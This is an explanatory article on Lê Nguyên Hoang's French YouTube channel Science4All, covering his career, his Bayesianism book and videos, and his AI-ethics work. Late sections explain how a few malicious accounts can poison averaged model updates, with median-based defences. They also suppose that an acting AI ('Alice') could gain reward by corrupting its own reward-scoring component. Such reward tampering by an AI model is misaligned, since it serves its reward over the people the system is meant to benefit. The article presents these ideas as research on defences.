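# Science4All: Lê Nguyên Hoang's French YouTube channel, from mathematics to AI ethics

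## How the channel began, who made it and who watches it

Lê Nguyên Hoang, an applied mathematician, writes and presents Science4All, a French-language YouTube channel about mathematics, science and the ethics of artificial intelligence. The channel grew out of a website of the same name that Hoang launched in April 2012, and it has around 240,000 subscribers.

### A website for many writers

Hoang planned the Science4All site as a shared platform where researchers and science enthusiasts could explain their subjects to outsiders. He recounts on its biographical page, *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, that many friends promised articles, but few wrote any, and fewer still took the time to write well. He started writing to keep the site going, then wrote a great deal and found that he loved it. He thanks five helpers by first name. When he wrote this account, probably around 2014, the site had 400 visits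 a day.

The articles are still online as an archive. Hoang says he wrote most of them and a few colleagues wrote the rest. Their subjects include Galois theory (the algebra that explains why some equations can't be solved by a formula), homotopy type theory (a recent proposal for rebuilding the foundations of mathematics), the ball used at the 2014 football World Cup, and the best route for Santa Claus. Many cover topics in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, and in game theory, such as the simplex method, fair division and evolutionary games. Those two fields were the closest to the doctorate Hoang was then writing. Judging by their titles, the articles were meant to explain advanced theory to readers with no training in it, and the videos later had the same aim.

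These articles and the first YouTube channel were in English. The channel began as a supplement to the articles, with recordings of talks and short videos introducing the articles. One hour-long talk covered the great ideas of twentieth-century mathematics. Hoang then added a series on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and the videos gradually became a project in their own right.

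In 2014 Hoang made a documentary in French, *La Magie des Mathématiques des Classes Préparatoires aux Grandes Écoles*, about the demanding post-school courses in which French students train for the entrance examinations of the country's selective engineering and business schools. It was an early sign of his later switch from English to French. On his page in those years, he recommended English-language channels such as Veritasium, Numberphile and VSauce for video, and two sources of good articles in French. These links suggest that French YouTube had more room for a mathematician than English YouTube, which may be why he switched, though he does not give this as his motive.

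### The move to French video

In *What Makes a Published Result Believable?*, a 2019 blog post and his first in a long while, Hoang wrote that much had happened since 2015 and that he had "gone French and YouTube, arguably quite successfully". He also warned readers not to expect another article for three years. The French channel therefore took over from the website some time between 2015 and 2019, most likely near the start of that period.

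Hoang's French channel drew a much larger audience than his English one, although the two covered similar material and French has fewer speakers. The English channel's page shows 8,830 subscribers. There, Hoang introduces himself as "best known for the French Science4All YouTube channel" and gives the French figure as 200,000, more than twenty times as many. Some of that gap must come from effort, since he largely stopped posting to the English channel, but it also fits the idea that he had found a French-speaking audience with fewer alternatives.

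The French videos came in series, each covering one theme over many episodes. Early themes included infinity, voting and democracy, and artificial intelligence. One of the voting videos, typical of the level, presented the randomised Condorcet voting system, a method Hoang had also formalised in a research paper. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who would beat every rival in a two-way vote, but sometimes there is none. Suppose a third of the voters rank the candidates A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so every candidate loses to another.

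When there is no winning candidate, the method looks for a winning lottery. It assigns each candidate a probability so that no rival would come out ahead, on average, against a candidate drawn from the lottery. In the circular example, each candidate gets one third, for the same reason that random play is the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors. If there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate is certain to be drawn. A programmer later turned the method into code that simulates elections and finds the winning lottery. The project's page, *Randomized Condorcet Voting System*, links to both the paper and the video. Few popular science channels show their presenter's own research, and fewer do so in a form that a viewer could implement.

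In format the main videos are plain. Hoang speaks to the camera from a script and puts a list of sources, often a long one, under the video. That habit mattered to people trying to sort good channels from bad. Hutin (2018), in *Les chaînes YouTube culturelles et scientifiques francophones*, an inventory supported by the French culture ministry, treated the citing of sources as a central problem of the medium and divided videos into four kinds:

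- vlogs, which are more or less spontaneous personal accounts;
- awareness videos, on important subjects but without much scientific depth;
- popularisation, whose makers are usually rigorous and cite their sources;
- teaching, built somewhat like a course.

Science4All falls between the last two. Its sourcing and tone are typical of popularisation, but a long series whose episodes depend on earlier ones is closer to a course.

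Hoang has also made podcasts, which are looser in format than his scripted videos. He makes *Axiome* with Thibaut Giraud, a philosopher who runs the popular channel Monsieur Phi, and interviews guests on *Probablement* ("Probably"). A third, *Robustly Beneficial*, is about AI safety and is part of the channel's later shift to that subject.

### Hoang's training and posts

Hoang took an engineering degree at the École Polytechnique, near Paris, one of the schools that the preparatory classes train students to enter. He then moved to Canada for a doctorate in applied mathematics at Polytechnique Montréal, where he belonged to GERAD, a research centre for decision analysis. He worked on Bayesian games, in which players do not know what the others want or know and so must reason from probabilities. He also worked on fair allocation, the problem of how to divide something among people who value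 its parts differently. He returned to both subjects on the channel, to Bayesian ideas in his enthusiasm for probability as a theory of knowledge and to fair allocation in the videos on voting.

He also won first prize in a contest in which doctoral students explain their thesis to a lay audience in three minutes. In 2015 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and in 2016 he joined EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. In early 2020 AMLD, a machine-learning conference held at EPFL, introduced him as a science communicator at EPFL since 2016.

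Few universities had a post like Hoang's. His French title was *médiateur scientifique*, according to *Science communication and recommendation* (2020), the notice for a seminar he gave at the industrial research laboratory NAVER LABS Europe. French writers on the subject distinguish *médiation* from *vulgarisation*, or popularisation. According to Blanchard (2025), in *La médiatisation des vulgarisateurs scientifiques sur YouTube*, popularisation is one-way communication from an expert to as large an audience as possible, whereas mediation leaves room for an exchange. Hoang's daily work at EPFL seems closer to popularisation. He ran two YouTube channels for the school of computer and communication sciences. Wandida offered short lectures that he calls "mini-MOOCs", after massive open online courses. The school launched ZettaBytes in November 2016 to present big ideas of computer science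 to a general audience, and Hoang interviewed researchers for it.

For several years, Hoang made videos for his job during the day and for his own channel the rest of the time. The ZettaBytes page shows 8,780 subscribers, a small fraction of what his personal channel had, even though he managed both and an established university backed ZettaBytes.

His work at EPFL also shifted towards research. A later biography, SICT Doctoral School's *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, lists "researcher in security of AI algorithms" before "communicator of computer science". On his English channel, Hoang said he researched the safety and ethics of collaborative machine learning, in which many parties help train one model and some may be careless or hostile. By then he was working on the problems he described to viewers. This gave him positions to defend, so his later videos are better taken as an informed participant's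 case than as neutral exposition.

Orange, the French telecommunications company, later named Hoang one of the eleven members of its Data and AI Ethics Council, alongside the roboticist Raja Chatila and the philosopher Mark Hunyadi. The company set up the council on 23 March 2021 with its chief executive as chair, according to Science & You's *3 Questions to Sabine Martin, Orange Regional Director for Lorraine*. Orange says it chose the members for their independence. Its *Ethical AI* describes the council's role as giving opinions on ethical questions that the company's data and AI systems raise. Because the council has only an advisory role, the post is best read as a sign of Hoang's standing.

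It is less clear exactly when Hoang left EPFL. Avis d'experts, a Swiss listing of academics' media appearances, still gave EPFL as his affiliation on 24 November 2022, but such labels can be out of date. Polytechnique Insights' *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, a biography that was online by July 2024, places his time at EPFL in the past. The biography on his own site still places him there, but it is old. A departure in 2022 or early 2023 would fit with the founding of his next venture, the company Calicarpa, which Swiss Cyber Storm's *Dr. Sébastien Rouault* dates to 2023. Hoang is its chief executive, and his co-founder, Rouault, holds an EPFL doctorate in the security of machine learning. According to My Podcast Data's notes on a podcast interview with Hoang, Calicarpa sells training and advice on the security of machine-learning systems, and Hoang is also president of the association behind Tournesol,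 a platform where people compare videos to say which should be widely recommended.

According to the same notes, he has written or co-written six books. The first, *La formule du savoir*, is about Bayesianism, the view that rational beliefs are probabilities revised in light of evidence. *Le fabuleux chantier*, with El Mahdi El Mhamdi, is about AI ethics, and *Turing à la plage*, with the EPFL computer scientist Rachid Guerraoui, is a gentler introduction to computing and AI.

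### Subscribers and views

Hoang's biographies usually carry a subscriber count, which makes it possible to follow the French channel's growth in outline.

| Date | Subscribers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | over 165,000 | AMLD |
| June 2020 | over 180,000 | NAVER LABS Europe |
| Undated, while Hoang was at EPFL | over 200,000 | SICT Doctoral School |
| By July 2024 | over 220,000 | Polytechnique Insights |
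| Undated, 2023 or later | 240,000 | My Podcast Data |

These are round numbers, and event organisers often copy a biography that is already out of date, so the intervals between them are uncertain. Still, the channel's growth seems to have slowed. It gained roughly 15,000 subscribers in the first half of 2020, and then something like 40,000 in the next four years. The faster growth coincided with the first Covid lockdowns, which may explain part of it. Growth slowed as the channel gave more of its time to the ethics of algorithms, but the figures are too coarse to show that the change of subject was the cause, and a channel will slow down whatever it covers once it has reached most of the people who like this kind of video.

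Science4All had 19 million total views when it had 240,000 subscribers. By comparison, Blanchard estimates that Science Étonnante, the physicist David Louapre's general science channel, drew about 6.2 million views with its 2022 videos alone. Science4All's whole catalogue, built up over many years, had thus drawn about three times as many views as one year of videos from a leading French science channel. That is a respectable result for videos with this much mathematics, though it is some way behind the leading channels.

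### Its place among French science channels

The field is fairly small. Hutin's inventory of November 2018 listed more than 350 French-language channels on culture and science, from literature to sport, and Blanchard notes that few French science channels pass a million subscribers. Science4All, with 240,000 subscribers, is well known within the field but not much known outside it.

The largest survey of the people who make such videos appeared in April 2021 in the journal *Frontiers in Communication*. Tania Louis, Pierre Masselot, Tobias Füchslin and Stéphane Debove analysed more than 600 channels and 70,000 videos, and questioned 180 creators. Sibaud (2021) summarised the results in *Statistiques sur la vulgarisation scientifique en français sur Youtube*. The creators were young and mostly men. A quarter had a doctorate and another 44% a master's degree, and they tended to stay within the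 field they had trained in. Most struggled to earn money from their videos, and more than half had a salaried job. Very few channels had started in recent years, so the period of rapid growth in new channels seemed to be over.

Hoang fits this portrait in most respects. He has a doctorate, had a salaried job and started before the boom. Less typically, his job was itself in science communication, and he has moved widely between fields, from relativity to voting theory to the ethics of AI.

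The survey found that audiences, like the creators, were young and male, provided that YouTube's own statistics are right. This is an average over hundreds of channels and may not describe Science4All's viewers. Its videos take patience with mathematics, so its audience could easily be older or more male than the average. Individual viewers' accounts are more concrete but only anecdotal. In an interview with Ingenius, a magazine of the École des Ponts engineering school, one person described finding Monsieur Phi, a neighbouring channel, by chance in the last year of high school, then following a small community of popularisers that included Hoang and Louapre, whose videos started the viewer's interest in science.

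Blanchard examined 176 French press articles, published between March 2016 and April 2022, about fourteen amateur science channels, including Science4All. The channels all had more than 15,000 subscribers and were active in June 2022, and nearly all belonged to the Café des Sciences, an association that vets science popularisers. The number of articles per channel ranged from none to 38. The articles treated the video makers as experts who could settle a question or steer a debate in 31% of cases, and made them the main subject in only 10%. Blanchard distinguishes two images that the press built up: the enlightening expert, with a degree and an academic position, and the inspiring amateur, who is young, passionate and funny. Hoang would probably be among the experts, but this is a guess from his biography, because Blanchard identifies the channels in the results only by number.

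### What a recommender system does

A channel's subscriber count is a weaker guide to who sees its videos than it seems, because much of that depends on YouTube's recommender system, the algorithm that chooses which videos to show each user. Such systems typically start by picking a few hundred candidates from an enormous catalogue, based on what the user and similar users have watched before. They then predict how the user would respond to each video, for instance how likely the user is to click and how many minutes they would watch. They show the videos that score best and use what the user does next as data for later predictions.

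The company that runs a recommendation system decides which response counts as a good one. Waag's *Science4All*, an entry on the channel in a guide to understanding algorithms, summarises the channel's central lesson as the idea that recommendation is an optimisation problem, and that optimising for engagement rather than truth or well-being is a choice with foreseeable harms. The entry also calls the videos more technically ambitious than most French-language material on AI.

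Hoang came to the subject partly through his work on YouTube. In an email quoted in VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, he said that being a science YouTuber had quickly made him very worried about recommendation algorithms and campaigns by trolls. *Science Communication Desperately Needs More Aligned Recommendation Algorithms* (Hoang, 2020) makes the point academically, starting from the fact that people watch a billion hours of YouTube a day and that misinformation spreads widely there. However careful a populariser is with sources and proofs, an algorithm that measures neither still greatly affects whether anyone watches.

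## The series on Bayesianism and the book La formule du savoir

*La formule du savoir* came out in June 2018, and a long series of videos on the same subject followed. Both argue for Bayesianism, which rests on a single formula, Bayes' rule.

### Bayes' rule and published results

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E comes in:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before taking the new evidence into account. P(E|H), the likelihood, is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the overall probability of seeing the evidence, averaged over the hypothesis and its alternatives. The result, P(H|E), is the posterior.

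Hoang introduces his book to readers of the internet forum LessWrong in *The equation of knowledge* (Hoang, 2020). He writes P(E) out in full, with one term for each rival theory, and compares theories to people placing bets. A theory gains credence if it gave a high probability to what then happened, and it loses credence only if its rivals gave that outcome a higher probability, so nobody can judge a theory on its own.

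*Equation of Knowledge* (Hoang, 2020), the English edition of the book, uses the trial of Sally Clark as one of its main examples. In 1999, a jury convicted Clark, an English solicitor, of murdering her two infant sons. The prosecution stressed how rarely two babies in one family die of natural causes. But double infant murders are also very rare, and the jury needed to know which was rarer.

In his 2019 post on whether to believe published results, Hoang applies the rule to science itself, using what he calls a toy model. Researchers test an accepted theory, for instance that a drug does nothing, and journals publish only the tests that reject it. It is easiest to work with odds, the probability that the theory is wrong divided by the probability that it is right, because P(E) then cancels out:

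odds after publication = prior odds × power / (threshold × clickbait)

Power is the probability that the test rejects the theory if the theory is wrong. The threshold, which many fields set at 5%, is the probability that the test rejects the theory if the theory is right. Hoang calls publication bias "clickbait", meaning how much more readily journals publish a mistaken rejection than a correct one, since mistaken rejections tend to be more surprising.

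For clinical tests of drugs, Hoang suggests prior odds of 1 to 10. He puts the ratio of power to threshold at about 3 for tests at the 5% level and about 7 at the 1% level. These are cautious versions of estimates by the statistician Valen Johnson. Hoang lowers them because faulty instruments, biased analysis and misconduct raise the real rate of false alarms above the official one. Leaving clickbait out for the moment, the estimates give these results:

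| Estimate | Test level | Power / threshold | Odds that the drug works | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoang | 5% | 3 | 0.3 | 23% |
| Johnson | 5% | 4 to 6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 29% to 38% |
| Hoang | 1% | 7 | 0.7 | 41% |
| Johnson | 1% | 14 | 1.4 | 58% |

If 100 out of 1,100 drugs work, and the test passes 70% of the working drugs and 10% of the useless ones, then 70 working drugs and 100 useless ones pass. The working drugs are 70 of the 170 that pass, which gives the 41%.

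At the 1% level, the answer depends on how much one lowers Johnson's figure, and Hoang admits that his own figures are extremely approximate. He also describes the odds as "much smaller than 1", which is too strong a description of 0.7. His larger conclusion, that most published results are probably wrong, depends on the clickbait term, which he doesn't quantify. If journals were twice as likely to publish mistaken results as correct ones, the 41% would fall to 26%.

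The model is more convincing as an argument for taking priors seriously. Parapsychologists often run randomised, double-blind trials, so their method is hard to fault. Hoang argues that their results still don't convince because the effects they look for had almost no credibility to begin with. Priors can also vary far more than thresholds do, because evidence multiplies. If each of a thousand observations multiplies the odds against an idea by only 1.26, those odds reach about 10 to the power of 100. Particle physicists use a threshold of around one in ten million, yet they quickly dismissed a report of neutrinos travelling faster than light. An unnoticed equipment error was much more likely than one in ten million, and more likely than a failure of relativity.

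### The thesis of the book

EDP Sciences published the 402-page *La Formule du Savoir* (Hoang, 2018), and an English translation followed two years later. Hoang argues that Bayes' rule is sufficient for a complete philosophy of knowledge, covering science, law and everyday decisions. He wants people to ask how credible a theory is instead of whether it is true. In this scheme, Karl Popper's principle that scientists should try to refute their theories becomes a special case, because a theory is refuted when it assigned zero probability to the observed evidence.

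Hoang's argument is partly mathematical. He cites a theorem that, under mild assumptions, only Bayesian methods are "admissible", meaning that no other method does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. This supports Bayesian methods, but less strongly than it sounds. Ignoring all data and always giving the same answer can also be admissible, since no method beats that answer in the one case where it is right. The theorem also leaves open which prior to use, and most of the dispute is about that.

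Hoang makes the rest of his case by covering a wide range of subjects in the book's 22 chapters, including privacy, auctions, evolution, memory and the brain. In the chapter on evolution, he points out that the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how populations compete, look much like Bayes' rule. A theory gains credence by predicting better than its rivals, much as a species gains ground by reproducing faster than its competitors. He uses the parallel to consider when ideas that spread among scientists deserve belief, and argues that a consensus often deserves more credence than any single paper or scientist, especially if the scientists have seen plenty of data that could have changed their minds.

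The probabilist David Aldous was not persuaded by this side of the book. In *The Equation of Knowledge* (2020), a review for the Mathematical Association of America, he found many of the connections "strained", the treatment of each topic superficial, and the whole remote from statisticians' daily work. He would not give the book to a complete beginner, but he praised its lively style and would recommend it to students who come to office hours with questions about the philosophy of science. The publicity for the English edition quotes the praise and omits his remark about strained connections. Stan Lipovetsky was warmer in his review for the journal *Technometrics*, *The Equation of Knowledge* (2021), where he recommended the book to a wide audience and noted that Hoang often writes Bayes' formula in emoji.

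Aldous's criticism seems fair for the evolution chapter. Two processes can follow similar equations without either being a form of reasoning, so the resemblance helps explain Bayes' rule but is little evidence for Bayesianism.

### Solomonoff's demon

Hoang calls his ideal reasoner Solomonoff's demon, after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who devised the theory behind it in the 1960s. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introduction in dialogue form, describes the method as predicting a sequence by Bayesian updating, starting from a mixture of all computable probability distributions.

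Bayes' rule works only if every theory assigns a probability to every possible observation. Solomonoff added the requirement that a computer program be able to calculate those probabilities. The list of all theories then becomes a list of programs. In the usual version, each program's prior halves with every extra bit of length, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with a prior 1,024 times as large.

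Suppose the data so far are a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1. A short program prints "01" forever. Another prints "01" for the first million digits and only zeros after that. Both fit the data perfectly, but the second needs extra instructions for when to switch, so it is longer and has a lower prior. The demon therefore expects the alternation to continue. Simpler explanations are more probable without any separate rule in their favour, which is why many people see the theory as a justification of Ockham's razor.

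No machine can do what this demon does, however fast it is. To add up the weights, the demon must know what every program will print. Some programs run forever without printing another digit, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them.

A second argument rules out even a cleverly designed computable substitute. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, presents the theory as an attempt to build a universal predictor that meets two plausible requirements of computability, and generalises an argument of the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that this attempt fails. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can write a program that consults it at every step and prints whichever digit the predictor gives the lower probability. The program's output is computable, but the predictor never gives the correct next digit more than an even chance, so it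 can't learn that sequence.

Specialists disagree about the value of Solomonoff's theory as an unreachable ideal. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend it as an answer to the philosophical problem of how to reason from past cases to future ones. Sterkenburg criticizes the claims that it justifies Ockham's razor and that it can serve as an ideal for machine learning. One difficulty for the first claim is that a program's length depends on the programming language, and a strange hypothesis can be very short in a sufficiently odd language.

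### Bayesianism for limited reasoners

Hoang accepts the impossibility and writes that pure Bayesianism "is doomed to fail" in practice. Roughly a third of the book is about approximations.

The most important of these is sampling. A sampler starts from one theory, makes a small change to it, and compares the two versions. If the new version is more credible, the sampler moves to it. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new version's credence divided by the old one's. Over a long run, the share of time spent on each theory approaches its posterior probability. Each step needs only a ratio, so P(E), the sum over all rival theories that makes the exact calculation so demanding, again cancels out. Statisticians call this family of methods Markov chain Monte Carlo.

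A short run of the method stays close to its starting point. Hoang suspects that human brains do something similar, and that this explains some cognitive biases, because people stop thinking before they have moved far from their first idea. The method's success on computers doesn't establish that brains work this way.

Hoang turns to tools such as the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects, to deal with limited memory. The filter keeps an estimate and its uncertainty, updates both with each new reading, and discards the reading. He recommends judging forecasts with proper scoring rules, under which forecasters get their best average score by stating the probabilities they really believe.

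### The video series and its COVID-19 episode

Hoang presented the series in its title as a universal philosophy of knowledge. It followed the French book and seems to have run from 2019 to 2022, reaching its thirtieth episode around the spring of 2020. The later episodes apply the theory to subjects the book does not cover at length.

Episode 30, *Faut-il précipiter les tests des traitements contre le COVID-19 ?* ("Should we rush the tests of COVID-19 treatments?"), is about adaptive trials. At the time, doctors had wards full of patients and several candidate drugs, none of them proven to work. In a classic randomised trial, researchers assign patients to the treatments in fixed proportions and compare the results at the end. In an adaptive trial, they decide in advance how early results will change the rest of the trial, for example by sending more patients to the treatment that is doing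 better.

He concentrates on a mathematical model of this choice, the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds of paying out, and may put coins into poor machines while trying to find the best one. In a trial, each machine represents a treatment and each coin represents a patient.

Suppose one treatment cures 60% of patients and another 40%, and a trial has 200 patients. An even split cures 100 on average. If the doctors split the first 40 patients evenly and then give the better treatment to 80% of the rest, they cure about 110. If they had known from the start which treatment was better, they would have cured 120. But the early results may mislead them, and if they commit too soon, they could give most patients the worse treatment.

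Thompson sampling is a standard Bayesian way to strike the balance. The researchers start with a prior over each treatment's cure rate and update it after each patient. With a flat prior, a treatment that has cured six of eight patients has an estimated cure rate of 7/10, and one that has cured three of eight has 4/10. For each new patient, the computer draws a random cure rate from each treatment's posterior and picks the treatment with the highest draw. A treatment with poor results still gets some patients while its true rate is uncertain, but fewer as evidence against it accumulates.

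Hoang presents adaptive trials as faster and more rigorous than classic ones. The case for speed is stronger than the case for rigour. If few patients receive the weaker treatment, the final comparison is less precise. If care improves during the trial and most later patients get the favoured treatment, that treatment will look better than it is unless the analysis corrects for when patients were treated. The algorithm also has little to adapt to when results take weeks to arrive.

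Hoang pointed viewers to some of the doubts himself. The nine sources under the video include a paper whose title asks whether Bayesian adaptive trials are a dream for statisticians only, and a news item about cancer specialists who disagree on what clinical trials are for. He also quoted a 2015 review by Villar, Bowden and Wason, who found that bandit theorists constantly cite clinical trials as their motivation, "yet little of the resulting theory has ever been used" in them.

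### Objections to Bayesianism

The oldest complaint is that two honest scientists can start from different priors and draw different conclusions from the same data, which seems to make science a matter of opinion. The statistician Ronald Fisher wanted to rid statistics of this subjectivity, and Hoang quotes Solomonoff's view that the attempt "profoundly damaged the understanding of statistics". Hoang replies that "prior" means the same as "current state of knowledge" but sounds worse, and that ignoring what one knows is irrational. In the book, he deliberately chooses a word with bad connotations, titling a chapter "All Hail Prejudices".

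This answers people who want no prior at all, but it helps less when two people disagree about the current state of knowledge. Hoang concedes that judging a prior usually takes a lot of expertise.

In the podcast clip *Bayesian Statistics vs. Epistemology*, Vaden Masrani raises a related objection, that Bayesianism as a theory of knowledge has trouble explaining where hypotheses come from. He also argues that looking for supporting evidence encourages confirmation bias. He doesn't think these problems necessarily undermine Bayesian statistics. Solomonoff's demon avoids the first problem because it starts with a list of every computable hypothesis, which a human scientist doesn't have. On Hoang's account, a theory's credence depends on its rivals, so a scientist who hasn't thought of the right theory will put too much trust in the wrong ones.

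Since the ideal is impossible to reach, it is also unclear whether people should try to imitate it. *Against strong bayesianism*, an online essay, gives an example. An ideal Bayesian never updates on old evidence because it has already drawn every consequence from that evidence. A person who copied this habit would ignore everything they had learned so far, including whatever made Bayesianism look attractive. Hoang's approximations avoid this problem, since he never tells readers to copy the demon's habits. But he also holds that some learning algorithms succeed because they resemble Bayes' rule, and a resemblance found only after they have succeeded is weak evidence for that claim.

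Frequentists, the main rival school in statistics, object to the goal itself. For them, a probability describes how often something happens in the long run, so a particular theory cannot have a probability of being true. In *Principes de la démarche bayésienne en statistique*, lecture slides written from the Bayesian side, Parent and Soubeyrand (2019) explain that a frequentist's confidence is in the procedure, not in the unknown value. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value 95% of the time.

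The main attraction of this approach is error control. A regulator who uses a 5% threshold will approve about 5% of useless drugs, whatever anyone believed beforehand, and no company can improve its chances by proposing a favorable prior.

Hoang answers that doctors and patients instead need to know the share of approved drugs that are useless, which was 59% in his example at the 1% level. He is right that people often confuse this share with the false-alarm rate. The guarantee also fails when researchers run many tests and report only the best one, which is called p-hacking. With twenty independent tests of true theories at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. But frequentists have corrections for multiple tests, and Hoang's own formula uses a test's power and threshold as inputs, so a Bayesian reading a drug trial also has good reason to want its errors controlled.

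### Ideas that Hoang took into his work on AI

Some of Hoang's later concerns about AI already appear in these writings. At the end of his 2019 post, he asks which research deserves publicity, much the same question that the designer of a recommender system has to answer for every user. He would favour results that change what people ought to do over those most likely to be true, such as a study that raises someone's estimate of the risk of nuclear war this century from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻³. The reader would still think a war unlikely but should act differently. Hoang says that the general form of this question, including what people ought to communicate, belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to earn rewards. He mentions AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines Solomonoff's predictor with the pursuit of reward.

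In the book's last chapter, on ethics, Hoang defends "Bayesian consequentialism", which means judging an action by its probable consequences. He stresses that unlikely catastrophes matter too, as long as their probability is not negligible.

In a comment under his LessWrong post, Hoang wrote that he had not yet found time to research how far honest Bayesians can agree when a few malicious members have infiltrated their group. He called this "Byzantine" agreement, using the computer science term for systems in which some participants may behave arbitrarily or maliciously. He didn't mention machine learning, but the problem closely resembles his research at EPFL on models that many parties train together.

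The book also contains a section on clickbait and another on "the magic of YouTube". The second is in a chapter where Hoang tries to get readers to question their firmest beliefs by going through his own. He credits his change of mind mostly to the people and information around him, and suggests that improving this environment may be the key to helping others change their minds.

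## The turn to AI ethics and "robustly beneficial" AI

In September 2018, three months after *La formule du savoir* came out, Hoang posted a research agenda for AI safety, *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Hoang, 2018), which he revised in February 2020. Its subject is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people want rather than a poor substitute such as watch time. A book on AI ethics followed in November 2019, then a podcast, and in 2020 the Science4All video *La bataille de l'information* ("The battle for information"). The Bayesian series was still running, so the channel changed subject more gradually than Hoang's research did.

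In the roadmap, Hoang's reason for the change is that algorithms increasingly learn their behaviour from data. The greatest influence people still have over them is the choice of objective, the quantity an algorithm tries to maximise. He thought the problem was already urgent because of the reach of recommender systems.

As a YouTuber, Hoang also competed for attention himself. *L'attention est devenue le nouveau pétrole* (Kaufmann, 2019) quotes an interview in which he told the magazine Usbek & Rica that companies like Instagram now seek attention instead of profit. He said the same of YouTubers, and added that he did not make his own channel for the money. He overstated the contrast between attention and profit, since Instagram sells its users' attention to advertisers. His claim is fairer for YouTubers, because a presenter who doesn't want money still needs viewers.

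### El Mhamdi and learning from bad data

Hoang wrote the book with El Mahdi El Mhamdi, who had just completed a doctorate in Rachid Guerraoui's laboratory at EPFL. El Mhamdi studied how the "Byzantine" problem of malicious members in a group affects machine learning. He explained this work in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *The Byzantine Generals’ Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning* (2019).

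People's reactions to a video produce gradients, which are small corrections to the parameters of the platform's model. Standard systems average these gradients. El Mhamdi compared this with a billionaire walking into a room of poorly paid academics. The average salary jumps, but the median, the salary in the middle of the ranking, barely moves. Suppose nine viewers each push a video's score down by 1 and one hyperactive account pushes it up by 50. The average correction is +4.1, so the score rises, even though the median correction is −1. El Mhamdi thought that a dozen people running twenty accounts could gain this kind of influence by commenting early, attracting replies and making follow-up videos. He was describing a generic platform and did not claim to know how YouTube weighs its users' behaviour.

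A median works less well on real models, which have millions of parameters. Honest corrections differ slightly in every parameter, and an attacker can concentrate the same overall difference in a single one. With a million parameters, the attacker can shift one of them by about a thousand times the normal disagreement (a thousand being the square root of a million) and still look no more unusual overall than an honest contributor. El Mhamdi and his colleagues therefore combined a median of whole corrections with a median for each parameter. This protects the model better, but it needs three quarters of the contributors to be reliable.

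No kind of median helps when most contributors on a topic are wrong. El Mhamdi feared this was happening with vaccines, because people who trust vaccines seldom make videos about them. He wanted to give recognised experts more weight on such topics, but someone would have to decide who counts as an expert.

### The argument of Le fabuleux chantier

Hoang and El Mhamdi launched their book *Le fabuleux chantier: rendre l'intelligence artificielle robustement bénéfique* ("The fabulous endeavour: making artificial intelligence robustly beneficial") at EPFL on 28 November 2019. They start from algorithms already in use. Humans have long relied on outside tools, from language to printing, to store and spread information, and now they also let algorithms choose what they read and watch. EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI* quotes El Mhamdi on the common fear that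 nobody will be able to switch off a future AI. He said millions of people already can't turn off their smartphones, because apps learn how to keep them attached.

The next step in the argument is that these algorithms optimize for attention. Guillaume Chaslot, who worked on YouTube's recommendation engine in 2010 and 2011, recalls in *The Toxic Potential of YouTube’s Feedback Loop* (2019) that one of his main tasks was to increase the time people spent on the site, a goal that seemed harmless to him then. An algorithm with that goal can do political damage without having a political aim. If people prefer videos that confirm what they already think, it can raise watch time by showing them more of those.

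The side effects are large because the systems are so widely used. Hoang and El Mhamdi list hate speech, sexist bias, addiction, conspiracy theories and anti-vaccine propaganda, among others. In the roadmap, Hoang points out that a recommender system that makes billions of decisions a day would make thousands of mistakes daily even if it were right 99.9999% of the time. El Mhamdi went further and called some recommender systems the "killer robots" of today, according to EcoCloud, an EPFL research centre. He was referring to the return of diseases that vaccines prevent. This is the weakest part of the argument, because it assumes that the videos changed people's minds and that this led to missed vaccinations.

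Hoang and El Mhamdi hold that repairing these systems is both an ethical and a technical problem. El Mhamdi complained that computer scientists pass such questions to ethicists, who pass them back. In Hoang's example, someone may prefer to watch a cat video but would prefer to prefer a mathematics video. He calls the second kind of wish a volition. An engineer who accepts that recommendations should follow volitions must still find data that reveal them, and Hoang suggests that people's answers to direct questions may do this better than their clicks. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon similarly argued that recommendations should follow what users would choose with more information and more time to think. Designers may mistake their own tastes for everyone's better judgement. Hoang would not leave the decision to them, and turns to methods for combining the preferences of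 many people who disagree.

### What "robustly" adds to "beneficial"

For Hoang and El Mhamdi, a robustly beneficial system does good even when its data, its users or its designers' assumptions are flawed or hostile. A hate-speech filter, for instance, would not be robustly beneficial if it worked well in the laboratory but failed once people learned to evade it.

Hoang divides the task into five jobs, each with a named character, so that researchers can work on them separately.

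| Character | Job | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Erin | Collects data | Fake news and hacked posts get into the data |
| Dave | Works out the likely state of the world | Someone plants data to mislead him |
| Charlie | Scores how desirable each state is | People disagree, or want things they later regret |
| Bob | Turns the scores into rewards | The rewards favour something other than the real goal |
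| Alice | Acts, for instance by recommending videos | She harms many people in pursuit of her rewards |

Dave applies Bayes' rule to rival accounts of the world, including accounts in which someone has tampered with the data. Bob's job is harder than it looks, because if Bob simply passed on Charlie's scores, Alice could get more reward by corrupting Charlie's calculations than by improving the world. Hoang wants Bob to reward Alice for making the other components more reliable, but admits that nobody knows how to do this well.

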